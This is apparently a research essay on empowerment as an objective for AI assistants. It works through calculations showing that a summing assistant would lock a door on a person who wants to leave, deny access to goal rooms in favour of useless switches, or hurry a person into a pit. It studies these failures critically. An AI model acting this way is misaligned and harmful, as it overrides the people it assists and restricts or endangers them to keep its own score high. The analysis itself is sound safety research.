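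Using REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm that adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, Schneider and colleagues tried practice with various single horizons and then trained the agent on every possible goal cell, for 835 runs in all. Practice helped at every horizon, but it helped less when the horizon was very short, and performance fell when it was too long. The best single horizon depended on the environment. The weighted sum, with λ = 0.95 and H = 32, did well without tuning the horizon to each environment. They report that the results were sensitive to n but largely insensitive to λ.

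The gains were largest for the simplest algorithms. They were smaller for DQN, a method that learns the value of each action, but practice still helped DQN agents learn faster and perform better in the end. Practice made no clear difference for PPO, a more elaborate relative of REINFORCE. A separate test, on a grid that pushed the agent sideways in 20% of its moves, used a fixed five-step horizon, so it provides no evidence about the weighted sum.

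For an assistant the question is what the sum does to finished tasks, and these experiments don't touch it. Moving from practice to the real task changed only the reward, so reaching a goal cell never trapped the agent. The 21-by-21 room can fill the gap. With λ = 0.95 and H = 32, which makes 33 horizons, a new calculation gives these totals:

| Where the person is | Weighted sum over 33 horizons |
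|---|---|
| centre of the room | 115.8 bits |
| ordinary corner | 96.1 bits |
| corner leading through the corridor to the hall | 74.1 bits |
| absorbing corner | 0 bits |

The weights add up to 16.3, so these are large numbers only because they add many scores together. The ordinary corner costs 17% of the centre's total, compared with 22% for a ten-step horizon on its own. The sum therefore softens the worst horizons without removing the penalty. (The centre's total rises by less than 0.1 bits in the version with the corridor.)

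At the absorbing corner every term is zero, so the sum is zero for any λ and any H. Changing λ only changes how much the score drops when the person finishes. As λ approaches 0, the score shrinks to one-step empowerment and the drop shrinks to 2.32 bits, the smallest this method allows. The corridor also scores low, even though it leads to a region more than twenty times the size of the room, because the near horizons carry the most weight and count only the corridor.

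The weighted sum answers one of Turner and colleagues' objections. At place A, where empowerment alternates between 1 and 0, the sum with λ = 0.95 converges to 10.3 bits as the number of horizons grows. The two buildings with the red and blue rooms still tie, since they tie at every horizon in the sum.

### Counting whole paths

Turner and colleagues mention the alternative of counting paths instead of end points. The usual definition, as in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), counts only the state after the last action. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a broader form, in which the person may adjust each action to what has happened so far and every state along the way counts as part of the outcome. In a deterministic world, this whole-trajectory empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths within T steps.

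The new form gives the two buildings different scores: 1 bit for the one with two possible paths and 2 bits for the one with four. It also removes the alternation at A, where the score now runs 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. The score at an absorbing goal is still zero, because the only path from there is to stay. The new form also introduces a bias against absorbing goals even before the person has reached one, which is the subject of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' Proposition 2.

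In their example, a person stands in a hub with N rooms around it. Entering a room fulfils a goal, and the person can't leave afterwards. There is also a board with m on-off switches, none of them related to any goal. The robot can make the rooms accessible or the switchboard responsive, but not both. It doesn't know which room the person wants.

With a working switchboard, the person can flip one of m switches or wait at each step. Each sequence of choices produces a different sequence of states, so there are (m + 1)ᵀ paths over T steps and the score is T · log₂(m + 1). With N accessible rooms, the person decides only which room to enter and when, or never to enter one, so there are NT + 1 paths and the score is log₂(NT + 1).

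Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work out the case of 4 goals, 7 switches and 3 steps. The switchboard has 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits, and the rooms have 4 · 3 + 1 = 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises whole-trajectory empowerment therefore gives the person the switches and keeps all four rooms shut. The person is then certain not to get what they want, although they would be certain to get it if the rooms were open.

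A longer horizon widens the gap. The figures for 10 and 100 steps come from the same formulas, and the last column shows a new variation in which the person can move freely between the hub and all the rooms.

| Steps in the window | 7 useless switches | 4 absorbing goals | 4 goals the person can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 bits | 3.70 bits | 6.97 bits |
| 10 | 30 bits | 5.36 bits | 23.2 bits |
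| 100 | 300 bits | 8.65 bits | 232 bits |

The switches' score rises by 3 bits with every further step, because the person can always flip another one. With an absorbing goal, the person makes one decision that fixes the rest of the path. A longer horizon only adds more moments at which to make that decision, and because the score is logarithmic, each one adds less than the last. The last column shows that absorption causes this slow growth, since the same four goals would gain 2.32 bits per step if the person could enter and leave them freely.

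Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the switches outscore the goals at every window length if there are more switches than goals. With a long enough window, far fewer switches are enough. By their formulas, a single useless switch outscores 4 attainable goals once the window reaches 5 steps, and 1,000 once it reaches 14.

If the robot counts only end points, it still prefers the switchboard, but its margin stops growing at seven steps. After three steps the person can have set the seven switches to any of 64 positions, which is 6 bits, and from seven steps on to any of 128, which is 7 bits. The hub and the four rooms give 2.32 bits at every horizon. In this example, the change that fixed the case of the red and blue rooms makes the preference for useless options much stronger.

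This single example was constructed to show the failure, so it proves that the failure is possible but not how common it is. The argument for taking it seriously is that people's goals are few and coarse compared with everything they could affect. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean and not where each particle of dust lies. A detailed model of the room nevertheless counts every movable particle as a further set of options. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues place the result within a chain of bounds in which high empowerment guarantees nothing about whether the person can attain their goals.

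A designer could leave the switches out of the model, which would bring the switchboard's score down to zero. But to do that, the designer would have to know which parts of the world matter to the person, and empowerment was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary. It also would not change the score inside the rooms.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the two settings only at the starting state, and they note that an assistant in use would add up scores over the states that follow, which could change the result. Here, with their three-step window and an assistant's discount of 0.9, adding up the scores puts the open rooms further behind. With the switchboard on, a person who keeps trying the closed rooms stays at the hub with 9 bits at every step, for a total of 90. With the rooms open, the person enters the one they want at the first step, and the total stays at 3.70.

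## Three discount factors and the point at which blocking pays

An absorbing goal has zero empowerment at every look-ahead horizon, but this gives the assistant a reason to block the person only if it adds up empowerment over time. Whether blocking then scores higher depends on how much later steps count. Work on empowerment uses discount factors in three different places, and each affects the score of a finished task differently.

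The third discount, alongside the assistant's discount γ and the look-ahead discount λ, is the person's own, written δ here. It describes how much less a goal is worth to the person when it is far away. With δ = 0.9, a goal 20 steps away is worth about 0.12 times as much as one the person could reach immediately.

| Discount | What it weights | What it does to an absorbing goal |
|---|---|---|
| assistant's (γ) | later steps in the assistant's total | sets how heavily the zeros after arrival count against the options of someone who stays |
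| look-ahead (λ) | later outcomes within one state's score | leaves the goal at zero but changes the scores of the states before it |
| person's (δ) | goals that take longer to reach | changes what a distant goal adds before arrival |

The three discount factors are easy to confuse because papers often use the same letter for them. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, a single γ sets how far ahead empowerment is measured, how the assistant weights later steps and how much the person values later reward. Raising γ to lengthen the look-ahead also makes the assistant more patient and assumes a more patient person.

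### The break-even point in the exit example

With the door open, the person has log₂ 5 bits now. With probability 1 − p they are still among the four places at the next step and the same situation repeats, weighted by γ. Otherwise they are at the goal and add nothing more. The total V therefore satisfies

V = log₂ 5 + γ(1 − p)V, which gives V = log₂ 5 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The locked room is worth log₂ 4 / (1 − γ). Let r be the fraction by which the fifth place raises the score, so r = log 5 / log 4 − 1, or about 0.161. Opening wins when

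(1 + r)(1 − γ) > 1 − γ + γp

and this simplifies to

γ < r / (p + r)

The thresholds below are new calculations from this formula.

| Chance of leaving at each step (p) | Average number of steps before leaving | The assistant opens if its discount is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.244 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.446 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.617 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.942 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.994 |

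The assistant opens when the rough horizon 1/(1 − γ) is shorter than 1 + r/p steps, which is one step plus about a sixth of the person's average stay. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the limit on p from 0.018 to about 0.0016, so the assistant then opens only if the average stay is more than 600 steps.

The condition can also be written without a constant p. If the person arrives at the goal after T steps, the open door is worth log₂ 5 · (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), and opening is better than blocking when the average value of γᵀ is below 1 − log 4 / log 5, or 0.139. Fox interprets discounting as a chance of stopping, so γᵀ is the chance that the process is still running when the person arrives. The assistant therefore opens the door if the person has less than a 13.9% chance of reaching the goal before the process stops.

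The assistant gives an exit to a person who will never leave and withholds it from one who wants to go out. People usually think about doors the other way around, because an exit matters more to someone who wants to use it, and a person who will never leave loses very little if it is locked. At γ = 0.9, the assistant opens the door for someone who will certainly leave at the 19th step and locks in someone who will leave at the 18th.

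The total is higher when the person has an exit available and falls when they use it. It has no term for whether the person wanted to leave, so a stronger wish to leave affects it only by raising p, the chance of that loss. If the assistant estimates p from behaviour, a person who walks up to the door and tries the handle gives it more reason to lock the door.

Jamming the door for one step has the same break-even point as locking it for good, because log₂ 4 + γV exceeds V exactly when log₂ 4 / (1 − γ) does. A larger room lowers the break-even discount, because the exit then adds proportionally less. With 100 places instead of four, all one step apart, r falls to about 0.0022. A determined person then gets out only if the assistant's discount is below 0.0022, and someone who stays 100 steps on average gets out only if it is below 0.18.

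### Drawing the future state at a random time

Schneider and colleagues propose a weighted sum that applies a look-ahead discount to a series of fixed horizons. Much recent work instead applies the discount when choosing the future state. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) notes that earlier papers differ in how they sample the state whose predictability they measure.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* draws a number of steps K from a geometric distribution, so that K = 1 has probability 1 − λ, K = 2 has probability (1 − λ)λ, and so on, with an average of 1/(1 − λ). The future state s⁺ is the state K steps ahead, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. The score of a state is I(a; s⁺ | s), the information that the person's current action a carries about s⁺. The assistant maximises the expected value of

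I(a₀; s⁺ | s₀) + γ · I(a₁; s⁺ | s₁) + γ² · I(a₂; s⁺ | s₂) + …

with λ set equal to γ.

At an absorbing goal every term is still zero, whatever K turns out to be.

Before the goal, the random draw makes a large difference, as a new calculation on the exit example shows. Suppose both discounts are 0.9, and a person leaves with probability p and otherwise moves to one of the four places at random. If the door is locked, the person's action determines only the next state, and after that they are equally likely to be in any of the four places. The state drawn is the chosen place with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325 and each of the others with probability 0.225. This gives 0.020 bits, compared with 2 bits when measured only one step ahead. Going through an open door has a permanent effect, so it shows up in every draw.

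| Chance of leaving at each step (p) | Total, door open | Total, door locked | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.20 | opens |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | opens |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.20 | opens |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.20 | locks |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | locks |

At p = 0.2, effective empowerment with a one-step look-ahead gives 20 bits for locking and 8.3 for opening, so the random draw reverses which action scores higher. The preferred action changes at a p of about 0.6. The assistant now lets out undecided people and locks in people who have decided, since a person whose next move is certain generates no information before or after leaving. This result also depends on the locked-in person pacing. If they stood still, both totals at p = 1 would be zero.

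The improvement comes from measuring actual behaviour. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) define a version that restores the maximum, which they call potential empowerment. Their agent chooses among "skills", rules of behaviour that react to what happens, instead of fixed action sequences. They draw the future state at a geometrically distributed time, so the discount sets the timescale of the measure. They then use the result as a reward in a separate discounted sum over the states the agent visits. The drawn state can be the present one, which lowers the scores somewhat. In a new calculation with both discounts at 0.9, the person has 1.63 bits behind a locked door, 1.92 bits with it open and zero at the goal. A summing assistant then opens the door only if p is below 0.020, almost the same threshold as for ordinary empowerment.

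### The theorem that ties empowerment to reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a formal reason to think that an assistant of this kind helps people. Write 𝓔 for the discounted sum of effective empowerment and J for the reward the person obtains on average over many possible reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem is

√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) · J

where e is the base of natural logarithms and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. A person with β = 0 acts at random, and one with a very large β nearly always does what is best for them.

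The theorem makes three assumptions besides this model of the person. Each possible reward function divides a fixed total among all the states at random, with every division equally likely. The person can reach every state with positive probability. Finally, γ is close enough to 1 in all three of its roles. The proof works in that limit because the distant future then stops depending on where the person is now, so their actions predict it only through what they reveal about the person's reward.

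An absorbing goal violates the reachability condition. The paper notes that the condition holds automatically in environments that reset to a random starting state, but with such resets the goal is no longer absorbing.

Even where the theorem applies, it gives only a lower bound on reward. High effective empowerment implies that J is at least (e/β)√𝓔, but zero empowerment implies only that J is at least zero, which is true anyway. The theorem therefore doesn't support treating a fall in empowerment as a fall in how well the person is doing, which is the step that causes the trouble. The bound also shrinks as β grows, so it is weakest for people who are good at getting what they want.

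The assistant still blocks the determined person as γ approaches 1. In the random-draw calculation, both totals shrink towards zero in this limit, but the changeover stays at about p = 0.6.

Ji and colleagues prove a related bound for potential empowerment. In worlds with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a reward it learns only later, if the distribution of possible rewards is isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction. They also prove that a highly empowered state may allow no adaptation at all if the distribution favours some rewards over others, as it clearly does for someone standing at a door with their coat on. In continuous worlds, they prove that a state can have unlimited empowerment and still allow arbitrarily little adaptation.

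### POWER: a finished task scores the average reward

The person's discount appears most clearly in POWER. Turner and colleagues designed this measure to study an artificial agent's own options; applying it to the person in the exit example is new. For a state s,

POWER(s, δ) = (1 − δ)/δ · average over R of [V*(s, δ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random and V*(s, δ) is the highest discounted total of that reward attainable from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not choose its starting state. The factor (1 − δ)/δ converts the remainder into an average per step.

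At an absorbing goal g, the person collects R(g) at every step, so V* is R(g)/(1 − δ). Subtracting R(g) leaves δR(g)/(1 − δ), and multiplying by (1 − δ)/δ gives R(g). The POWER of an absorbing state is therefore its average reward, whatever the person's discount. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, that is 0.5.

The person can go straight to the best of the four places and stay there. The best of N uniform draws averages N/(N + 1), so POWER is 0.8 with the door locked and 0.833 with it open. Finishing now lowers POWER from 0.833 to 0.5, while empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to zero.

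A summing assistant still locks the door. At γ = 0.9 the locked room is worth 8, and the open door, with a person who leaves at once, is worth 0.833 + 9 · 0.5 = 5.33. The break-even has the same form for any measure. If the score is a with the door locked, b with it open and c at the goal, opening wins when the average of γᵀ is below

(b − a) / (b − c)

For someone who leaves at the first step, an assistant that sums empowerment locks the door once its discount factor exceeds 0.32/2.32, or 0.139. For an assistant that sums POWER, the threshold is lower, at 0.033/0.333, or 0.1. Finishing lowers the score less under POWER, which by itself would raise the threshold, but the fifth place also adds only 4% to the score, compared with 16% for empowerment, and this smaller gain has the larger effect.

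The same expression implies that the assistant opens at every discount exactly when c is at least as large as a. The finished task must therefore score at least as high as the locked room, not just above zero.

POWER can meet that condition if the reward distribution is not the same for every state. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution which puts all the reward on a terminal state gives that state the highest possible POWER. Suppose the goal has a known reward x and the rewards of the four places stay uniformly distributed. At γ = 0.9, a determined person gets out once x exceeds about 0.79. To set x that high, the designer would already have to believe that going home is about as good as the best of the four places usually is, which is close to knowing the person's goal.

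The person's discount factor cancels out of all these figures, but it matters when good places take time to reach or the person cannot stay in them. In one of Turner and colleagues' worlds, an agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately. Its POWER is (2/3 + δ/2)/(1 + δ), which is about 0.67 for a very impatient agent and 0.58 for a very patient one, because a patient agent loses more from being unable to stay in the neighbouring state.

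Turner and colleagues also prove that two states have nearly equal POWER if each leads to the other with certainty in one step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 − δ. If the person can step back out of the goal, finishing therefore costs at most 0.01 at δ = 0.99, and a patient enough person loses practically nothing. No such limit applies to an absorbing goal, where the drop is 0.33 at every δ. (Heitzig and Potham's individual power uses the person's discount differently, to mark down goals that are slow to reach.)

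### What a low assistant's discount gives up

Since the assistant's discount factor causes the blocking, an obvious remedy is to lower it. In the exit example, the assistant that sums empowerment opens the door for every p when its discount factor is below 0.139. At zero, the assistant scores only the present state and the blocking stops.

Help often takes several steps to have an effect, and a low discount factor gives little weight to later effects. To clear a path, a robot may have to walk over to an obstacle and push it more than once before the person has any new options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports one comparison, in which an assistant with a discount factor of zero did far worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9.

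Lowering γ also makes the person less safe. Suppose the person doesn't want to leave, but opening the door lets in a flood, and T steps later every action leads to the same state for good. Opening the door then has the same value as it does when the person goes home after T steps, so the assistant makes the same choice. At γ = 0.9 it keeps the door shut if the flood would arrive, or the person would go home, within 18 steps. At γ = 0.13 it always opens the door, even if the flood would arrive at the next step.

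Intermediate discount factors only change how soon empowerment must fall to zero for blocking to pay. With γ = 0.5, the assistant lets a person leave at the third step, but it also lets in a flood that arrives at the third step. No value of γ separates the two cases, because discounting depends only on when empowerment falls to zero.

A longer look-ahead partly makes up for the low discount factor. An assistant that scores only the present state but looks ten steps ahead would find one reachable state behind the flood and five behind the harmless door, and would choose correctly both times. This works when the harm arrives within the horizon and the person cannot escape it. If the door led to a pit that the person could avoid but doesn't know about, the assistant would count the pit as a fifth option and open the door.

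## Whether the score stops at the goal or runs on

The assistant's discount sets how much the time after arrival counts, but the designer must also decide how to score that time. The episode can stop at the goal, with nothing more added to the total, or run on with the person in the goal state forever. With raw empowerment both rules give the same total, but the choice matters once the designer adds a constant to the score, takes an average, or cuts training into short runs.

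### Stopping and adding zeros

Stopping the score at the goal gives the same total as continuing with zero rewards forever. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses this to write episodic and continuing tasks in one notation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses "terminal state" and "absorbing state" interchangeably.

Suppose the person reaches the goal after T steps and the goal scores v at every step from then on. Running on adds

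γᵀ · v / (1 − γ)

to the total, and stopping adds nothing, so the rules agree only if v is zero. Raw empowerment meets that condition at an absorbing goal, so the assistant in the exit example locks the door under both rules.

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, prefers to avoid the extra absorbing state by letting the discount vary between transitions. A discount of 0 on one transition removes everything after it from the score. The agent can then go straight to a new start state, and the description of the world stays separate from the objective.

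That separation matters more for empowerment than for ordinary rewards. A designer sets rewards by hand and can assign zero to a state that exists only for bookkeeping. Empowerment is calculated from the transitions, so a state added to mark the end of a run is scored as one with no way out.

### A constant on every step

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* mentions a robot that must escape from a maze and receives −1 for every step until it does, so it hurries to leave. If 2 is added to the reward for every step and the episode stops at the exit, the robot earns 1 per step for as long as it stays inside, and it does best never to leave. If rewards continue after the exit and the 2 is also added there, every course of action gains the same 2/(1 − γ), so the robot still leaves.

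Adding a constant k to the score on every step raises every discounted total by k/(1 − γ) in a continuing task. In an episodic task that ends after T steps, it raises the total by k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which depends on T and therefore on what the assistant does.

The exit example shows the reversal. The totals are in bits, with the assistant's discount at 0.9, and the last two rows are new calculations:

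| Score per step | After the goal | Door open | Door locked | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empowerment | either rule | 2.32 | 20 | locks |
| empowerment − 3 | the episode stops | −0.68 | −10 | opens |
| empowerment − 3 | the goal state repeats | −27.7 | −10 | locks |

In the last row, the person scores −0.68 at the start and then −3 at every step at the goal, which adds −27. The gap between opening and locking is 17.7 bits, the same as in the first row. The middle row omits the −3s at the goal, so being in the locked room now gives the lower score.

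If the score stops at the goal, the assistant's choice flips once the designer subtracts more than about 1.96 bits per step. A per-step reward for being at the goal had the same threshold, because subtracting k bits from every step and stopping at the goal ranks the assistant's choices exactly as running on with the goal scored at k bits per step does. Subtracting 3 bits therefore has the same effect as scoring the goal above every other state in the example, since even the room with the open door scores only 2.32 bits.

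Some papers overlook whether the score stops at the goal or runs on. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) uses constant reward shifts to steer how an agent explores, and states that they do not affect the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this claim can fail when the agent enters a terminal state of an episodic task.

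*Addressing Reward Bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neutral Reward Functions* (2020) distinguishes survival bias, a preference for keeping the run going that positive rewards produce, from termination bias, a preference for ending it that negative rewards produce. Empowerment is never negative, so an assistant that sums it has survival bias. Subtracting 3 bits replaces this with termination bias. With the door open, the assistant loses 6.8 bits if the person stays for good and 0.68 if they leave at once, so an assistant that could push the person through the door, or into the pit, would do so.

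Constants also enter the reward without anyone intending to set the value of a finished task. One example is a small penalty per step, added to stop a robot from dawdling. Rewards learned from human preferences are another source, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). In the method it studies, people compare pieces of behaviour, and adding a constant to the learned quantity doesn't change how well it fits their answers. The constant is therefore arbitrary, but it can determine whether ending is desirable when tasks vary in length. The paper's remedy is to continue every task in an absorbing state with zero reward. It suggests that this problem may be part of why tasks are commonly given the same fixed length.

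### Averages instead of totals

An assistant could maximise the person's average empowerment per step of the episode. In the exit example, an episode with the door open lasts one step and averages 2.32 bits. With the door locked, the average is 2 bits, so the assistant opens it. The choice doesn't depend on how long the person takes to leave, because every step before leaving scores 2.32 bits. Adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change the choice either, because it shifts both averages equally.

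The average depends heavily on whether the episode stops at the goal. If the goal state repeats for ever, the long-run average with the door open is zero for anyone who eventually leaves, even after a thousand steps, so the assistant locks the door to keep the average at 2 bits. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the more general point that when the end of a task is modelled as an absorbing state, the share of time spent there approaches 100%, which leaves the long-run distribution of little use.

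Small changes in the layout or the person's route can also shift the episode average enough to reverse the assistant's decision. If a one-cell corridor separates the door from the goal, the person can go back, stay or go on from there, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Someone who leaves directly then averages (2.32 + 1.58)/2 = 1.95 bits, and the assistant locks the door. If they first spend two steps in the room, the average is 2.08 bits and the assistant opens it. The average also doesn't depend on whether the episode ends well or badly, so a door to the pit raises it to 2.32 bits just as the way home does.

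### Real ends and time limits

Training usually consists of many short runs, which often stop because they reach a step limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases. If the task itself lasts a fixed time, the limit is part of the environment, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. If the task has no natural end, the limit is only a training device, and the agent should learn as though the run had continued.

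The distinction between a real end and a time limit affects how the last step is calculated. Many learning algorithms estimate the total reward from a state as the reward for one step plus γ times the current estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. At a real end nothing follows, so the estimate is just the last reward. The algorithm should still include the estimate for the next state when an episode stops at a time limit. Pardo and colleagues describe leaving it out as a common mistake, because the agent then learns that no more reward is possible after the time limit.

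One demonstration uses a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, a cost of 1 for each move and a limit of three steps. An agent that knew the remaining time went to the nearest goal when it could arrive in time and otherwise stayed put. An agent that treated the limit as a training device learned to go for the more rewarding goal, which is right if the limit isn't part of the task. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time, which is wrong whether or not the limit is part of the task. In another experiment, a simulated one-legged robot trained on runs of 200 steps, with the limit treated as a training device, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

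Treating a training time limit as a real end changes whom the assistant in the exit example lets out. Without the limit, the assistant opens the door for a person who will leave at the 19th step or later. If training runs last ten steps and the code treats the tenth as a real end, then in a new calculation it opens the door for a person who will leave at the eighth step or later, because there is less time to accumulate bits in the locked room. For someone who would leave immediately, the limit changes the decision only if it is a single step, since two steps in the locked room are already worth 3.8 bits, compared with 2.32 for opening the door.

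An assistant that accounts for a genuine time limit also behaves oddly. Pardo and colleagues describe a state A, where waiting gives no reward, and a trap B, which gives a reward of 1 on entry and −1 at every step afterwards. With a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to wait in A and enter B at the last step. Similarly, if the assistant in the exit example could work the lock at every step, it would keep the door locked on a person who wants to leave until the last step it counts. It would then unlock the door and gain the extra 0.32 bits, when the person's departure could no longer lower its score.

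The opposite mistake is to treat a real end as a time limit. The code then adds an estimate of the goal state's value. Because the run restarts whenever it reaches the goal, the algorithm gets no data on steps taken from there and can't correct the estimate. If a neural network gives the goal about the same value as the room next to it, the open door scores 23.2 bits and the assistant opens it. That result comes from an error, and the same error would affect the value of the pit.

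Whether completing a task is a real end depends on what the model leaves out. Checkmate ends a chess game, but a person who has gone home carries on with their life outside the designer's model. Pardo and colleagues recommend keeping the term for future value whenever an episode ends early for a reason other than the environment itself, and many finished tasks end this way. An assistant's model gives the goal a value of zero, however, so that term has to come from somewhere else.

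### A new goal after each success

The score can run on after a goal is reached because another task follows. Pardo and colleagues built a simulation in which a ball pushes a cube to a target, and the target jumps to a new random position as soon as the cube touches it, so the task has no terminal state. Their corrected agent, trained on runs of 50 steps and tested on runs of 1,000, reached far more targets than the standard one. In the grid tests of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), a person's goal likewise moves to another open cell once they reach it.

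For the exit example the result depends on how the new goal arrives, as these new calculations show:

| What happens on reaching the goal | Door open | Door locked | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| the person walks on from there to any of the five places | 23.2 | 20 | opens |
| the person spends one step there, then the program returns them to the room | 12.2 | 20 | locks |
| the program returns them to the room at once | 20 | 20 | is indifferent |

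In the middle row, the person does not control the return from the goal, so the step at the goal still scores zero. Someone who heads for the exit every time therefore scores zero on half their steps, and the assistant opens the door only if the chance of leaving is below about 0.18 per step. A two-step look-ahead removes the problem because it counts the options in the room while the person is still at the goal. In the last row, the door leads to a place the person could reach anyway, so it adds no new destination and the exit no longer affects the score.

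When the person goes on to something else, the first version describes the world better than an absorbing goal does, and the assistant no longer has a reason to block the person from reaching the goal. It doesn't help when the task is the last of its kind, and it would hide a commitment that does narrow the person's options. If the program restarts after every end, including the pit, the assistant also loses its reason to protect the person from dying. Restarting only after successes avoids this, but the designer then has to specify which ends are successes.

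### Stopping the count at completion

Ending the count when the person reaches the goal doesn't change the total, because raw empowerment adds only zeros after that point. The 20 bits on the other side of the comparison come from a locked room where the person never finishes the task, so the count there never stops. To treat both sides alike, the count in the locked room would have to stop when the person would otherwise have left, and that moment can't be determined from the states actually visited.

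White tested a milder version, a soft stop, which reduces the weight of everything after a transition without removing it. In the test, a taxi loses 1 point per step and extra points for turning, and the turning penalty doubles once a passenger is aboard. With a full stop at the pickup, the taxi took the route to the passenger with the smallest penalty, but then had to turn more and finished with a total of −8. With a weight of 0.1 at the pickup, it arrived facing the right way and finished with −7.7.

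In the exit example, a weight of 0.1 is too low to stop the assistant from locking the door. If the person carries on among all five places after reaching the goal, that continuation is worth 23.2 bits, and the open door totals only 2.32 + 0.1 · 23.2 = 4.6 bits. The weight must be at least about 0.76 for the assistant to leave the door open, so it can be only slightly lower than the ordinary discount of 0.9.

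A misplaced stop can also make the taxi loop forever. When White attached the stop to being on the pickup platform with the passenger aboard, instead of to the pickup itself, the taxi collected the passenger and then kept returning to the platform, because each arrival cancelled the penalties for the rest of the journey. An assistant with a negative score per step could exploit a badly placed stop in the same way.

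### A stated value for the end state

The designer can also let the score run on and write in what the goal is worth. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) does this for imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's behaviour. It gives the absorbing state a reward of its own, r(s_a), so that the last step of a run is worth

r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r(s_a) / (1 − γ)

An extra marker in the state description shows that the run has ended. The program learns the reward for the ended state from the expert's runs and the agent's own, so the reward can be high for ends that the expert seeks and low for those the expert avoids. Computing the later values directly from the formula proved much less stable in practice than learning them step by step.

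In the exit example, let u be the value, in bits, of each step at the goal. By the break-even rule for any measure, the assistant opens the door at every discount once u reaches 2 bits, the value of the locked room. Once u exceeds 2.32 bits, the value of the room with its door open, the assistant gains by hurrying the person out. Between 2 and 2.32 bits, it neither blocks the exit nor hurries the person through it.

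That range is only as wide as the value of the exit. In a room with 100 places one step apart, it runs from 6.644 to 6.658 bits. If empowerment differs between the centre and the corners of a room, there may be no single u that works for every starting place. Repeating the person's last score from before they finished avoids this problem, because the assistant then loses nothing when they leave, but it also loses nothing when they fall into the pit.

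The assistant could learn the value of each ending from what people do, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* does with experts. It could then distinguish the pit from home, because people walk home and avoid pits, but it would be inferring which endings the person wants.

### Empowerment as a shaping potential

A different idea is to pay the assistant for changes in the person's empowerment instead of its level. Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, and it can go wrong when the agent finds a way to collect the extras over and over. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, found the form that avoids this. Choose a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, and add

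F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. They proved that the best policies stay the same, whatever Φ is.

The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over N steps the discounted extras are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … + γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the run began, so no action can change it. The other term shrinks to zero in an endless run, as long as Φ is bounded. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that single steps can still give positive extra reward. An agent may collect this reward at points around a loop, but going round again never raises its total.

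If the run stops at a state with Φ(s_N) ≠ 0, the leftover term depends on the agent's actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the rewards for entering them become 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward of its own whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at the state where a run stops. That state can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it.

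Empowerment meets this condition at an absorbing goal without any adjustment, because it is already zero there. The property that makes a summing assistant lock the door is the one that shaping requires. Take Φ to be the person's empowerment, and let x be its value before the assistant has decided about the door. A new calculation gives these extras in bits:

| Step | Door open | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
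| the assistant opens or locks the door | 2.09 − x | 1.80 − x |
| the person's first step | −2.09 | −0.18 |
| all later steps together | 0 | −1.62 |
| total | −x | −x |

Leaving the door open brings a larger gain at first and an equal loss when the person leaves. In the locked room, discounting gradually removes the gain. The totals are the same, so the assistant has no reason to lock the door.

The assistant has no reason to open it either. The total is −x for every policy, so in the laser room the robot would score the same whether it blocked the beam or stood in the human's way. If the assistant also has a task reward, as in Du and colleagues' formula, that reward alone determines which behaviour is best. Müller and Kudenko state that the incentive to end in a goal state has to come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create it.

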